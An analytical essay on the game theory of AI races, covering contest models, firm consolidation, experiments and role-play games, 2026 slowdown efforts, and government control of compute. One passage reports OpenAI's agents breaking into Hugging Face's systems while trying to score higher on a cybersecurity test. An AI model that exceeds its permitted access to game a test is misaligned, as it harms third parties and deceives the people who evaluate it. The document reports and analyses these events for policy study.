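The countries face a prisoner's dilemma over whether to unite their firms. Each does better by uniting them, whatever the other does, but if both do so, the race that follows leaves both worse off. A government therefore has a reason to merge its companies or take over their compute.

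Firms can also spend less on competing when the winner must give away part of the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines a promise by AI developers to donate much of their profits if those profits are extremely large, using a model close to Armstrong and colleagues'. If the winner among six independent firms had to give away half of the 120, the firms would compete for 60 and together spend 50 instead of 100.

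### Can more competitors make a race safer?

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, adds the risk of catastrophe to a plain Tullock contest. Each player chooses how tightly to restrain its AI. Loosening the restraint makes the AI stronger in the contest, but loosening it past an unknown level causes a catastrophe in which every player loses 1. Winning the contest is worth π, and losing it without a catastrophe is worth 0.

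Only the loosest restraint affects the risk of catastrophe, so a player that is more careful than the most reckless one gains no safety and lowers its own chance of winning. In equilibrium, all the players choose the same level of restraint, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others. The upper limit on that level depends only on the player with the highest π, because that player is the most tempted to loosen its restraints further.

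If risk rises steadily as restraints loosen, the lowest risk *r* that *N* players can sustain is given by

*r*/(1 − *r*) = ((*N* − 1)/*N*²) × απ/(1 + π/*N*),

as long as some restraint remains. Here α measures how much a small advantage matters. With α = 30, a player whose AI is 5% stronger than its only rival's wins 81% of the time. Suppose also that π = 0.1, so that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good:

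| Number of players | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 3 | 39% |
| 6 | 29% |
| 10 | 21% |

A single player has no rival and takes no risk, while two players accept a 42% chance of a disaster that both want to avoid. With more players the risk falls, because a slightly stronger AI is less likely to decide who wins, while dying in a catastrophe is just as bad for a player however many others die. These results describe the best equilibria. Maximum recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because a player gains nothing from restraint when everyone else has abandoned it completely.

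In this model, the risk is therefore highest with two players, and splitting two unitary states into firms would reduce it if all the firms had the same π. But a larger group is more likely to include a reckless player. If two players have a π of 0.05, the risk is 27%. Adding a third with the same π lowers it to 25%, but adding a third with a π of 0.1 raises it to 39%. Replacing a country's single payoff with the average of its firms' payoffs would miss this effect, because the average doesn't affect the outcome.

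### Dividing resources between speed and safety

A year later, Polborn reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which uses a different model. (Ethan Bueno de Mesquita is not the Bueno de Mesquita who wrote about Kennedy and the missile crisis.) In this model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

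They also find that firms can expect to benefit from AGI only if there are fewer than a critical number of them. When there are more, firms still race even though AGI's expected value to them is negative.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Several firms own equal parts of an industry's resources. Each puts a share *s* of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. If a firm gets to AGI first, its AGI causes a catastrophe with probability *s*. A firm gains 10 if it builds AGI safely, gains nothing if a rival does so, and loses 5 if any firm causes a catastrophe.

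Let *W* be what the race is worth to a firm while it is still going on. A firm that gets to AGI now receives 10(1 − *s*) − 5*s* on average and gives up *W*. Going faster also makes its own AGI riskier, which costs it 15*s*. These effects balance at

*s* = (10 − *W*)/30.

A firm is therefore more careful when the race is worth more to it. Extra firms make the race worth less to each, because each is less likely to win, and so they raise the risk. If putting everything into speed would bring AGI at ten times the firms' discount rate, the results are:

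| Firms | Value of the race to each firm (*W*) | Risk that AGI causes a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 18% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 28% |
| 4 | 0 | 33% |
| 8 | −0.8 | 36% |

The critical number of firms is four. With eight firms, every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would give each a payoff of 0. But a firm that quit while the others carried on would get about −1.4, because it would still suffer from a catastrophe and have no chance of the prize. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's authors work, Dziuda gives the same explanation for why companies keep racing. It could explain how AI executives can sincerely warn of disaster and still build the technology.

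*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this logic. Every player suffers the loss from a catastrophe no matter who deploys the AI, so the loss cancels out of the comparison that determines when to deploy, and a larger loss doesn't deter anyone. If a firm can make its own AI safer by slowing down, the loss cancels only partly. In the two-firm example, raising the loss from 5 to 10 would then make both firms more careful.

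#### What the model implies for policy

Consolidation reduces the risk in this model, from 36% to 28% in the example when eight firms merge into two. The same merger would raise the risk in Polborn's earlier model, where a catastrophe depends on the most reckless firm. In the simplified example, it depends on the firm that gets to AGI first. The earlier model's assumption seems closer to the present, when several companies have powerful models within months of each other. The simplified example would fit better if one company pulled far enough ahead to end the race. A policy of creating one national champion in each country would leave two players, and whether that is an improvement depends on which model is used.

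Whether limiting resources raises or lowers the risk depends on the number of firms. According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk reverses at the critical number of firms. In the example, a limit on compute that removed 80% of the industry's resources would raise the risk from 28% to 31% with two firms, and lower it from 36% to 35% with eight. A delay makes the race worth less to the firms when AGI is worth having, so they become less careful, but they welcome a delay when AGI isn't worth having. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, so that they have the resources for both speed and safety. The example leaves out that a compute limit also gives outside researchers and governments more time to prepare, however many firms there are.

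A firm can sometimes gain by committing itself to caution, though its rival may gain more. If one of the two firms in the example commits to putting 24% of its resources into speed, instead of 27.9%, its rival cuts its own share to 27.1%. The first firm's payoff rises by about 1% and the rival's by about 14%.

A cautious public project can also help. UChicago Harris describes a government-sponsored developer that puts safety first, which would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. This works only if the government wants caution. If officials built the project to beat China, it would be another competitor, probably with a great deal of compute.

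*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can also make firms deploy AI at the wrong time. They may deploy too early to get a first-mover advantage, especially if their technologies are similar. Or they may wait too long, because each hopes to learn from a rival's experiment without taking the risk itself. The frontier companies' rapid releases look much more like the first error. Waiting may be more common among the banks and hospitals that use their models.

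### A government that moves first

A government can be a player that sets the rules for all these companies before they choose. It works out how the companies would respond to each possible rule and picks the rule whose result it likes best.

For example, suppose the same six independent firms buy 100 units of compute at a price of 1 per unit. If both governments impose a tax that doubles the price, the firms still spend 100 but get only 50 units, so the race slows by half.

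If the United States alone raises the price of compute for its three firms by 10%, total compute falls by only 5%, from 100 units to 95, but the chance that an American firm wins falls from 50% to 38%. If it doubles the price, the American firms buy none, and the Chinese firms buy 80 units instead of 50. A 10% subsidy would raise the American chance to 63%. If both governments paid the subsidy, each country's chance would return to 50%, and the firms would buy 111 units in total.

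Each government therefore has a reason to speed up its own firms, even if both governments would prefer a slower race. The decision to race has moved from the firms to the governments. A government that cared more about safety than about who won could still choose the tax, and one whose officials owned shares in a chip company would favor the subsidy even more.

Economists were proposing such measures well before the present race. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, recommended taxing AI and using government purchases to influence what developers build. Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager (2023) modelled what happens when a government changes the price of compute for developers who divide their spending between safety and performance. In their model, a higher price improved safety among identical developers only if extra compute did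 more for performance than for safety. Subsidizing a developer that was much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually reduced the risk, but subsidizing one that was only a little more safety-conscious often increased it by intensifying competition.

A government moves first only if companies believe it will stick to its rule. If they expect a new president to remove a tax, or expect to lobby it away, they will plan for its removal. Their spending on elections then becomes part of the AI race, and a model in which the government sets the rules and companies then respond has the order of moves wrong.

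### A company with several principals

Groups other than governments can also reward or punish a company. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston (1986) studied common agency, in which several principals each try to influence the same agent by offering it a reward that depends on what it does. The agent then picks the action with the best total reward.

Suppose an AI company is indifferent between racing and pacing. Its investors would gain 6 if the company raced, while the government would gain 4 and the company's employees 3 if it paced. The investors will offer up to 6 for racing, but the government and employees can together offer up to 7 for pacing, so the company paces. The government and employees have to give it a combined 6 to match the investors' offer, perhaps through government contracts and lower wage demands.

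Bernheim and Whinston showed that if the principals know each other's interests and their offers reflect what the actions are worth to them, the agent chooses the action with the highest total value to itself and all the principals. This gives another condition under which a company can be modelled as one player, whose payoff is the total value to the company and everyone who can reward it.

That sum depends on who takes part. If the employees in the example leave or make no offer, racing wins by 6 to 4, even though nobody's preferences have changed. People who would suffer in a catastrophe but have nothing to offer the company don't count. A model that gives the company a large loss from a catastrophe therefore assumes that somebody is offering it something to avoid one.

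Amodei describes a similar process in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices led them to choose Anthropic. He writes that other companies then become much more interested in those practices. This "Race to the Top" works only because a company needs researchers as well as investors. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, so his account may be too flattering.

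### The attempts to slow down in autumn 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own training in response. The same month, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They say every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing AI development.

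The employees were asking somebody outside the race to change it, as a player would in a prisoner's dilemma or in the bad equilibrium of a coordination game. They also bypassed their employers, which is easier to explain if employees are separate principals than if each company is one player.

Some companies then slowed down temporarily. In Fortune (2026), former OpenAI employee Steven Adler called these changes a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Fudenberg and Koh's result on secrecy supports his objection.

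#### The call of 12 September

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators about the same access as its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. A company can take the first step alone, but the second requires several companies and a government, and the third requires governments that can commit their companies.

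Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported him the same day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had dissented two days earlier, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Nvidia sold chips to all of them, so a slower race would have reduced its sales without making it safer against a rival.

There are two possible explanations for the executives' support. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model implies that profit-seeking firms may want common rules because these relieve the pressure to neglect safety. Critics cited by Fudenberg and Koh warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Both explanations predict that the leading companies will ask for regulation, but they differ on what kind. A company that wanted protection would favour rules that were expensive for newcomers and did not restrict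 its own research. Amodei's later proposals include a waiting period for the most advanced models, which would restrict Anthropic itself. That counts against the idea that he only wants protection, though he could still lose interest when Congress starts to write the details.

#### The antitrust suit of 18 September

Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown, and that this reduces the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

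In the six-firm contest, such an agreement would be profitable but hard to keep. If every firm cut its spending from 16.7 to 10, each would still have a one-in-six chance of winning, and its average payoff would rise from 3.3 to 10. But if one firm broke the agreement and spent 27.5 while the others stayed at 10, its average payoff would be about 15. The firms would therefore need a way to detect and punish cheating, and the steps they took to set one up could serve as evidence against them in court.

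Antitrust law helps determine how many players there are. If one company owned all four laboratories, it could slow them down without an agreement. The law protects customers by keeping the companies separate, which is usually good, but here it also makes it harder for the companies to escape a race they say they don't want.

The companies disagreed about how much this mattered. Amodei wrote that some coordination would need government support, and he asked for a narrow waiver for safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had said at a hearing that he would never agree to one. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Huamani notes that Trump's administration wanted American laboratories to stay ahead of China. A federal court, a senator and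 the president could each affect whether the companies were allowed to cooperate, but none of them was deciding whether the United States as a whole would race or pace.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump met the leading AI executives at the White House. Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

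A voluntary accord is a weak first move by a government because it doesn't change what a company earns by racing, except perhaps through the company's reputation. Audits could still help if they let companies check on each other. The accord would matter more if companies expected it to become law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it law.

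#### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to projects such as alignment. This is almost exactly the choice in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, where a firm moves scarce resources from speed to safety.

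Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capabilities research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time these measures would buy. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), it puts the effect of the pretraining delay at a median of only two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, though it thinks its model understates this a little. The delay has so little effect because research continues in the meantime. The waiting periods do more, provided that companies keep to them throughout the period in which AI automates AI research:

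| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A company that can't use its newest model uses the one before it, which is only slightly worse. Because the estimates rely on the same group's model, their agreement with Lifland is not independent evidence, and a different model of how AI speeds up research could give quite different numbers. But even the four-month delay they estimate for a 60-day wait is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September.

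*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that the delay is substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may matter more to Anthropic than two or three days matter to everyone else. If so, Anthropic is giving up part of its position in the race, while the extra safety is shared with its rivals and the public. Firms then have a reason to free-ride on each other's restraint, and we would expect a company that cared only about profit to show very little restraint on its own.

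Anthropic might have done it anyway for several reasons. Its founders control the company's general vote and may care about safety for its own sake. Better security also protects Anthropic's own models from theft, so some of the benefit goes to Anthropic alone. Employees who had signed the July statement may have wanted it. Investors didn't seem to mind, as Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh 2026, citing Reuters), although one morning's price can move for many reasons. A common agency model can include all of these motives at once, which makes it hard to disprove.

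The commitment result in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model is easier to test. It implies that rivals should respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down too. If OpenAI and Google use the six weeks to pull ahead, either the announcement wasn't credible or the model doesn't describe their race. The statistician Olle Häggström doubts that the promise is big enough to matter. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares it to a driver slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

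Lifland also objects that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so American companies can't do it without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. The plan works only if the American government can stop its companies, keep them stopped during the negotiations, and start them again if the talks fail.

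## What do experiments and simulations of AI races show?

Researchers can't rerun real AI competition under different rules to see whether companies would have slowed down, so they have put volunteers, AI models and role-players into simplified races. These studies can test whether players behave as game-theoretic models predict, but they can't measure how much a real company or government fears a catastrophe.

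### A race for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* describes an online game in which pairs of participants played competing companies. In every round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 points each. Each round also paid a point or two, and unsafe development always paid more than safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

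Unsafe choices exposed the winner, but not the loser, to a setback that wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The risk was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had made unsafe choices half the time faced a 30% risk.

The paper's formulas give these average scores for players who make the same choice in every round:

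| Maximum risk | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

In the 10% version, racing is dominant, and the players do slightly better when both race. In the 60% and 90% versions, the table shows a coordination game, but players can also mix safe and unsafe turns. One unsafe turn beats a rival who always plays safe, and in a nine-round race it carries only a 10% setback risk, even in the 90% version. If players can also copy their rival's last move, the equilibrium is to start unsafe in the 10% and 60% versions, and to start safe and then copy the rival in the 90% version.

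The main analysis in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) covers 338 people. They chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% at 60%, and 56.4% at 90%. The paper's evolutionary model, in which players tend to switch to strategies that earn more, predicts about 99%, 98% and 2% at those three risk levels with its standard settings. People therefore responded to the risk far less than the model predicts. This may be partly because the stakes were small, since working out the best strategy takes more effort than most people would make for £2.

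Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles before the race, would influence how often they made unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. The best predictor of a player's choice was the rival's last move. After a rival's unsafe choice, the odds that a player would choose unsafely were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%.

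The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, a player who was one step behind had about a third higher odds of choosing unsafe development than a player who was level. This difference is barely statistically significant, and only in an analysis that also accounts for the player's first move. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated pattern reverses, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe development again. That may be because people who prefer unsafe development tend to get ahead by using it. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

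Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. The setback also harmed only the winner, whereas a real catastrophe could kill the loser too.

One person played each company in this game, so the experiment can't test whether real companies behave as unitary actors. It does show that equilibrium predictions can be inaccurate even when there is no disagreement within a company. There is better evidence for a looser prediction from the repeated games, that players respond to what their rivals do.

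### AI models in the same race

Pham and colleagues gave this game to seven language models, with copies of each model playing against each other. They compared 60 players per model with 340 of the human participants over the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

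GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average but doesn't play like a person. Pham and colleagues predicted each choice from five facts about the race, such as who was ahead. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. People's play was also much more varied. The researchers' software sorted players into eleven common patterns of play. All eleven occurred among people, while the Claude Opus 5 players all fell into two of them.

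Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost all the time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. It was unsafe 33% of the time overall, which implies that it was also safe at 60%. Two copies playing each other therefore got the higher of the two joint results in the table above at every risk level. Each copy scored 61 points instead of 59 when the risk was low, and 59 instead of 27 or 7 when it was higher. Pairs of people often failed to do this. But a copy of the same model is an unusually predictable rival, so the result is weak evidence of how Claude would play against a person or another company's model.

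Pham and colleagues' results suggest that if researchers used AI models as stand-ins for governments, the answer would depend heavily on the instructions. They added a sentence to the prompt describing the company's executive, with six versions ranging from very cautious to very fond of risk. Switching from the most cautious version to the most risk-loving one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a researcher told a model to play a cautious China, the result would mostly reflect the word "cautious".

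A language model can also produce sensible-looking moves without keeping track of the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. The larger models in the comparison may well do better, but there are no reported results for them on this test.

Another 180 races among three, four or five companies used two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16% of the time with three companies, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe between 84% and 87% of the time. These results don't settle whether more competitors make a race safer, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. If everyone plays safe, each company earns 1 point a round in a two-company race but loses 0.2 points a round in a five-company race.

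### Do groups play more like the textbook player?

A group, such as a board or a team of executives, usually makes a company's important decisions. Economists have compared groups with individuals in many laboratory games. *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (Charness and Sutter, 2012), a review of this research, concluded that groups are more likely than individuals to choose what standard game theory predicts.

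One example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of some money. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Players who care only about money should accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer very little. Individuals usually offer much more. Bornstein and Yaniv (1998) found that groups offered less than individuals did and were willing to accept less.

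Playing closer to the theory can lead to better or worse results, depending on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the theory predicts that both sides race. Tim Wildschut and colleagues (2003) reviewed 130 comparisons of groups and individuals in games that mix cooperation with conflict, many of them prisoner's dilemmas, and found that groups were generally more competitive. In coordination games, however, Francesco Feri, Bernd Irlenbusch and Matthias Sutter (2010) found that teams were much more successful than individuals at reaching the equilibrium that was best for everyone.

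If these results carry over to AI, replacing a lone decision-maker with a committee could make a race more or less likely. In the RAND model, the game changes when the harm from a catastrophe passes a threshold. A committee would be more likely than a lone decision-maker to race when the harm is below the threshold, and more likely to settle on mutual pacing when it is above.

The groups in most of these experiments are a few people who talk for several minutes and then receive equal payments, so they have no reason to want different outcomes. The experiments therefore test whether discussion helps people pursue a shared goal, and leave out the conflicts between investors, founders and employees. Conversable Economist's *Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (2012) quotes Charness and Sutter's description of firms as "often interacting and overlapping groups", a structure that a group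 of three students lacks.

Groups can move further from the theory when their members decide separately. Klaus Abbink and colleagues (2010) ran a contest in which each member of a team chose how much of their own money to spend on beating another team. Theory predicted that a team would spend as much in total as an individual playing alone. Teams spent much more than individuals, and about two and a half times the predicted level towards the end of the experiment. When members could punish each other, teams spent more than eight times that level. These results cast some doubt on the prediction that companies on the same side will free-ride on each other's efforts. In a real race, patriotism or pressure from colleagues could also raise spending, though companies that answer to investors have stronger reasons to watch their costs.

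In three large foreign policy experiments, Joshua Kertzer, Marcus Holmes, Brad LeVeck and Carly Wayne studied biases that make people more hawkish, such as taking bigger gambles to avoid a loss. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether they had a leader or decided as equals. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Wayne says this challenges the idea of groups as "a panacea for improving decision-making". A government that thinks it is losing an AI race might therefore take a reckless gamble even if the whole cabinet discusses it first.

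These findings are compatible with Charness and Sutter's, because a group can be good at working out its best move in a simple game and still misjudge a rival. Evidence from outside the laboratory is less favourable to groups. Studies of mutual funds, where mistakes cost real money, have found team-managed funds do no better than funds managed by one person, and sometimes do worse.

### Governments and companies as separate players

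Unlike these experiments, Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, treats a government and its companies as separate players. Its four teams are the governments of the United States and China and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, every team secretly commits to two policy actions and divides its researchers among AI projects. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, usually with 8 to 12 people.

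Some races were between companies alone, especially when governments ignored the risks and let companies act freely. In most games, governments competed through their companies by funding them, buying their services or forming partnerships with them. In a large minority of games, states competed directly, which often required nationalising companies.

When both governments stayed largely out of the race, American companies tended to develop the most advanced AI quickly but often neglected safety. China sometimes responded with force. When governments were more involved, companies had more resources, and the players usually formed an American bloc and a Chinese bloc. These races often ended in last-minute negotiations, most of which failed. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI.

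The players for China and its company often sat at the same table and planned their actions together without being told to, whereas American companies asked their government for favours, such as lighter regulation, and deceived it more often. When American companies formed a partnership with the government, they often kept the final decision about deploying the AI, while the government provided military protection.

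This result is weak evidence for the common view that China is a single player and the United States is not, because the participants were mostly from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles. They were acting out what they believed about China, so the games show only that educated Westerners expect Chinese companies to obey the state, which a survey could also have shown.

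The rules shaped the results too. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think nationalisation handled coordination best, especially when the two countries also had an agreement. Nationalising was easier in China, partly because an American team that tried it had to pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. The facilitators had built their own view of the two political systems into the game, so its results can't confirm that view.

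Agreements to slow down were rare and fragile. After teams signed one, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one powerful team defected. The facilitators also almost always offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to wait because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though many players worked on AI risk or were training to do so.

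The players had little reason to wait, however. Nobody would actually die if the AI was unsafe, and the session would soon end, so a team that defected would not face the consequences in later rounds. The players also had no real constituents. A dice roll, adjusted for events such as high unemployment, decided the American elections. Fear of losing office might lead a real president to hold back or to race, and we can't learn which from elections decided by dice.

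The evidence is also limited, given how many games were played. The three facilitators, who designed the exercise and wrote the paper, relied on their recollections and had written records of only 17 games. Their account is useful for finding possibilities missing from a model, such as a company that accepts its government's protection and then deceives that government, but not for estimating how likely those possibilities are.

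Some evidence supports role-play as a method of prediction. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites research on past conflicts in which people predicted decisions badly when told to imagine themselves in someone else's place, while groups who acted out the roles did much better. Researchers could check those predictions against what had happened, but they can't yet do that for a race to superintelligence.

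An earlier version of the exercise, which Avin and colleagues describe in the same paper, split each government and company into separate players. The American government had a president and a secretary of defense, China's had a president and a defence minister, and each company had a chief executive and a head of its AI laboratory. In the few games played this way, some alliances formed between people in different organisations, including between the heads of rival laboratories. A model with one player per company can't represent such an alliance. The later version gave each government and company a single team, so its 43 games can't show how often people within a government or company would have sided with another team.

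## What would nationalising AI compute require, and would it create a single player?

A government that can't get its AI companies to act together might try to take over something they all need, most obviously compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity they use to train and run their models. Strictly speaking, nationalisation means transferring private assets to state ownership, but people also use the word for weaker kinds of control. Some of these would let a government influence the pace of AI development at a much lower cost.

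### Five degrees of control

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, and uses 60 to train new models and 40 to serve customers.

| Form of control | What the government could do | US example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Learn that 60 units go to training | President Biden's 2023 order on AI |
| Priority order | Get the 10 units it needs before anyone else is served | Routine defence purchasing |
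| Equity stake | Collect a share of the profits, and vote if its shares carry votes | The purchase of about 10% of Intel in 2025 |
| Direction of use | Cut training to 20 units, or make the company serve the armed forces on the government's terms | The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 |
| Seizure | Put its own managers in charge of all 100 units | The railways in 1917 |

Control doesn't always increase down the list. When the government bought its stake in the chipmaker Intel, it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier it had acquired a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which gives the president a veto over decisions such as closing plants but no claim on profits. A government that wants to set the pace of AI development needs control, which an ownership stake doesn't guarantee.

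Writers on AI policy use the term "soft nationalisation" for a government gradually gaining control of firms through contracts, rules, stakes and threats while ownership stays private. Events in 2026 moved the United States some way in that direction, though officials were pushing for different things.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that barred the use of Claude models for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree. He threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, if it refused.

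Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that the legality of such an order would depend on what it demanded. If Hegseth demanded only Claude without the contractual restrictions, the government could argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the product, and that it sold no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the Act doesn't clearly allow the government to demand one. Such an order might also violate Anthropic's freedom of speech.

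He adds that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. The threat did not change it. MeriTalk reports that Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and that Hegseth then labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In August a judge in San Francisco ruled for the company, writing that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties based principally on Anthropic's critique of the Administration's views", as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the other law by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

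While the litigation continues, the Pentagon can't buy Claude but other agencies can, and military contractors may use it except in their work for the Pentagon. No single American player would choose this policy. Rozenshtein also points out that the government treated Anthropic's technology as both essential to national defence and a danger to it, two positions that are hard to reconcile. A game theorist might see the contradiction as a bargaining tactic, because both threats were ways to punish a refusal. Hegseth may have seen it that way too, but he didn't control the judges who decided how much punishment Anthropic would suffer.

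### Government stakes in AI companies

In June 2026 Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. According to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026), one proposal was for OpenAI to donate shares to a public wealth fund, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. In early July Sam Altman was reportedly suggesting that each leading AI company give the government 5% of its equity (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, citing the Financial Times). A few days later, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that the two had not discussed a stake. Trump was still undecided in October, when he told TIME, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

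A 5% stake would change the government's financial interest in a company less than it seems, because the federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21%. If a company made a $100 profit and paid out everything left after tax, the stake would raise the government's total from $21 to about $25.

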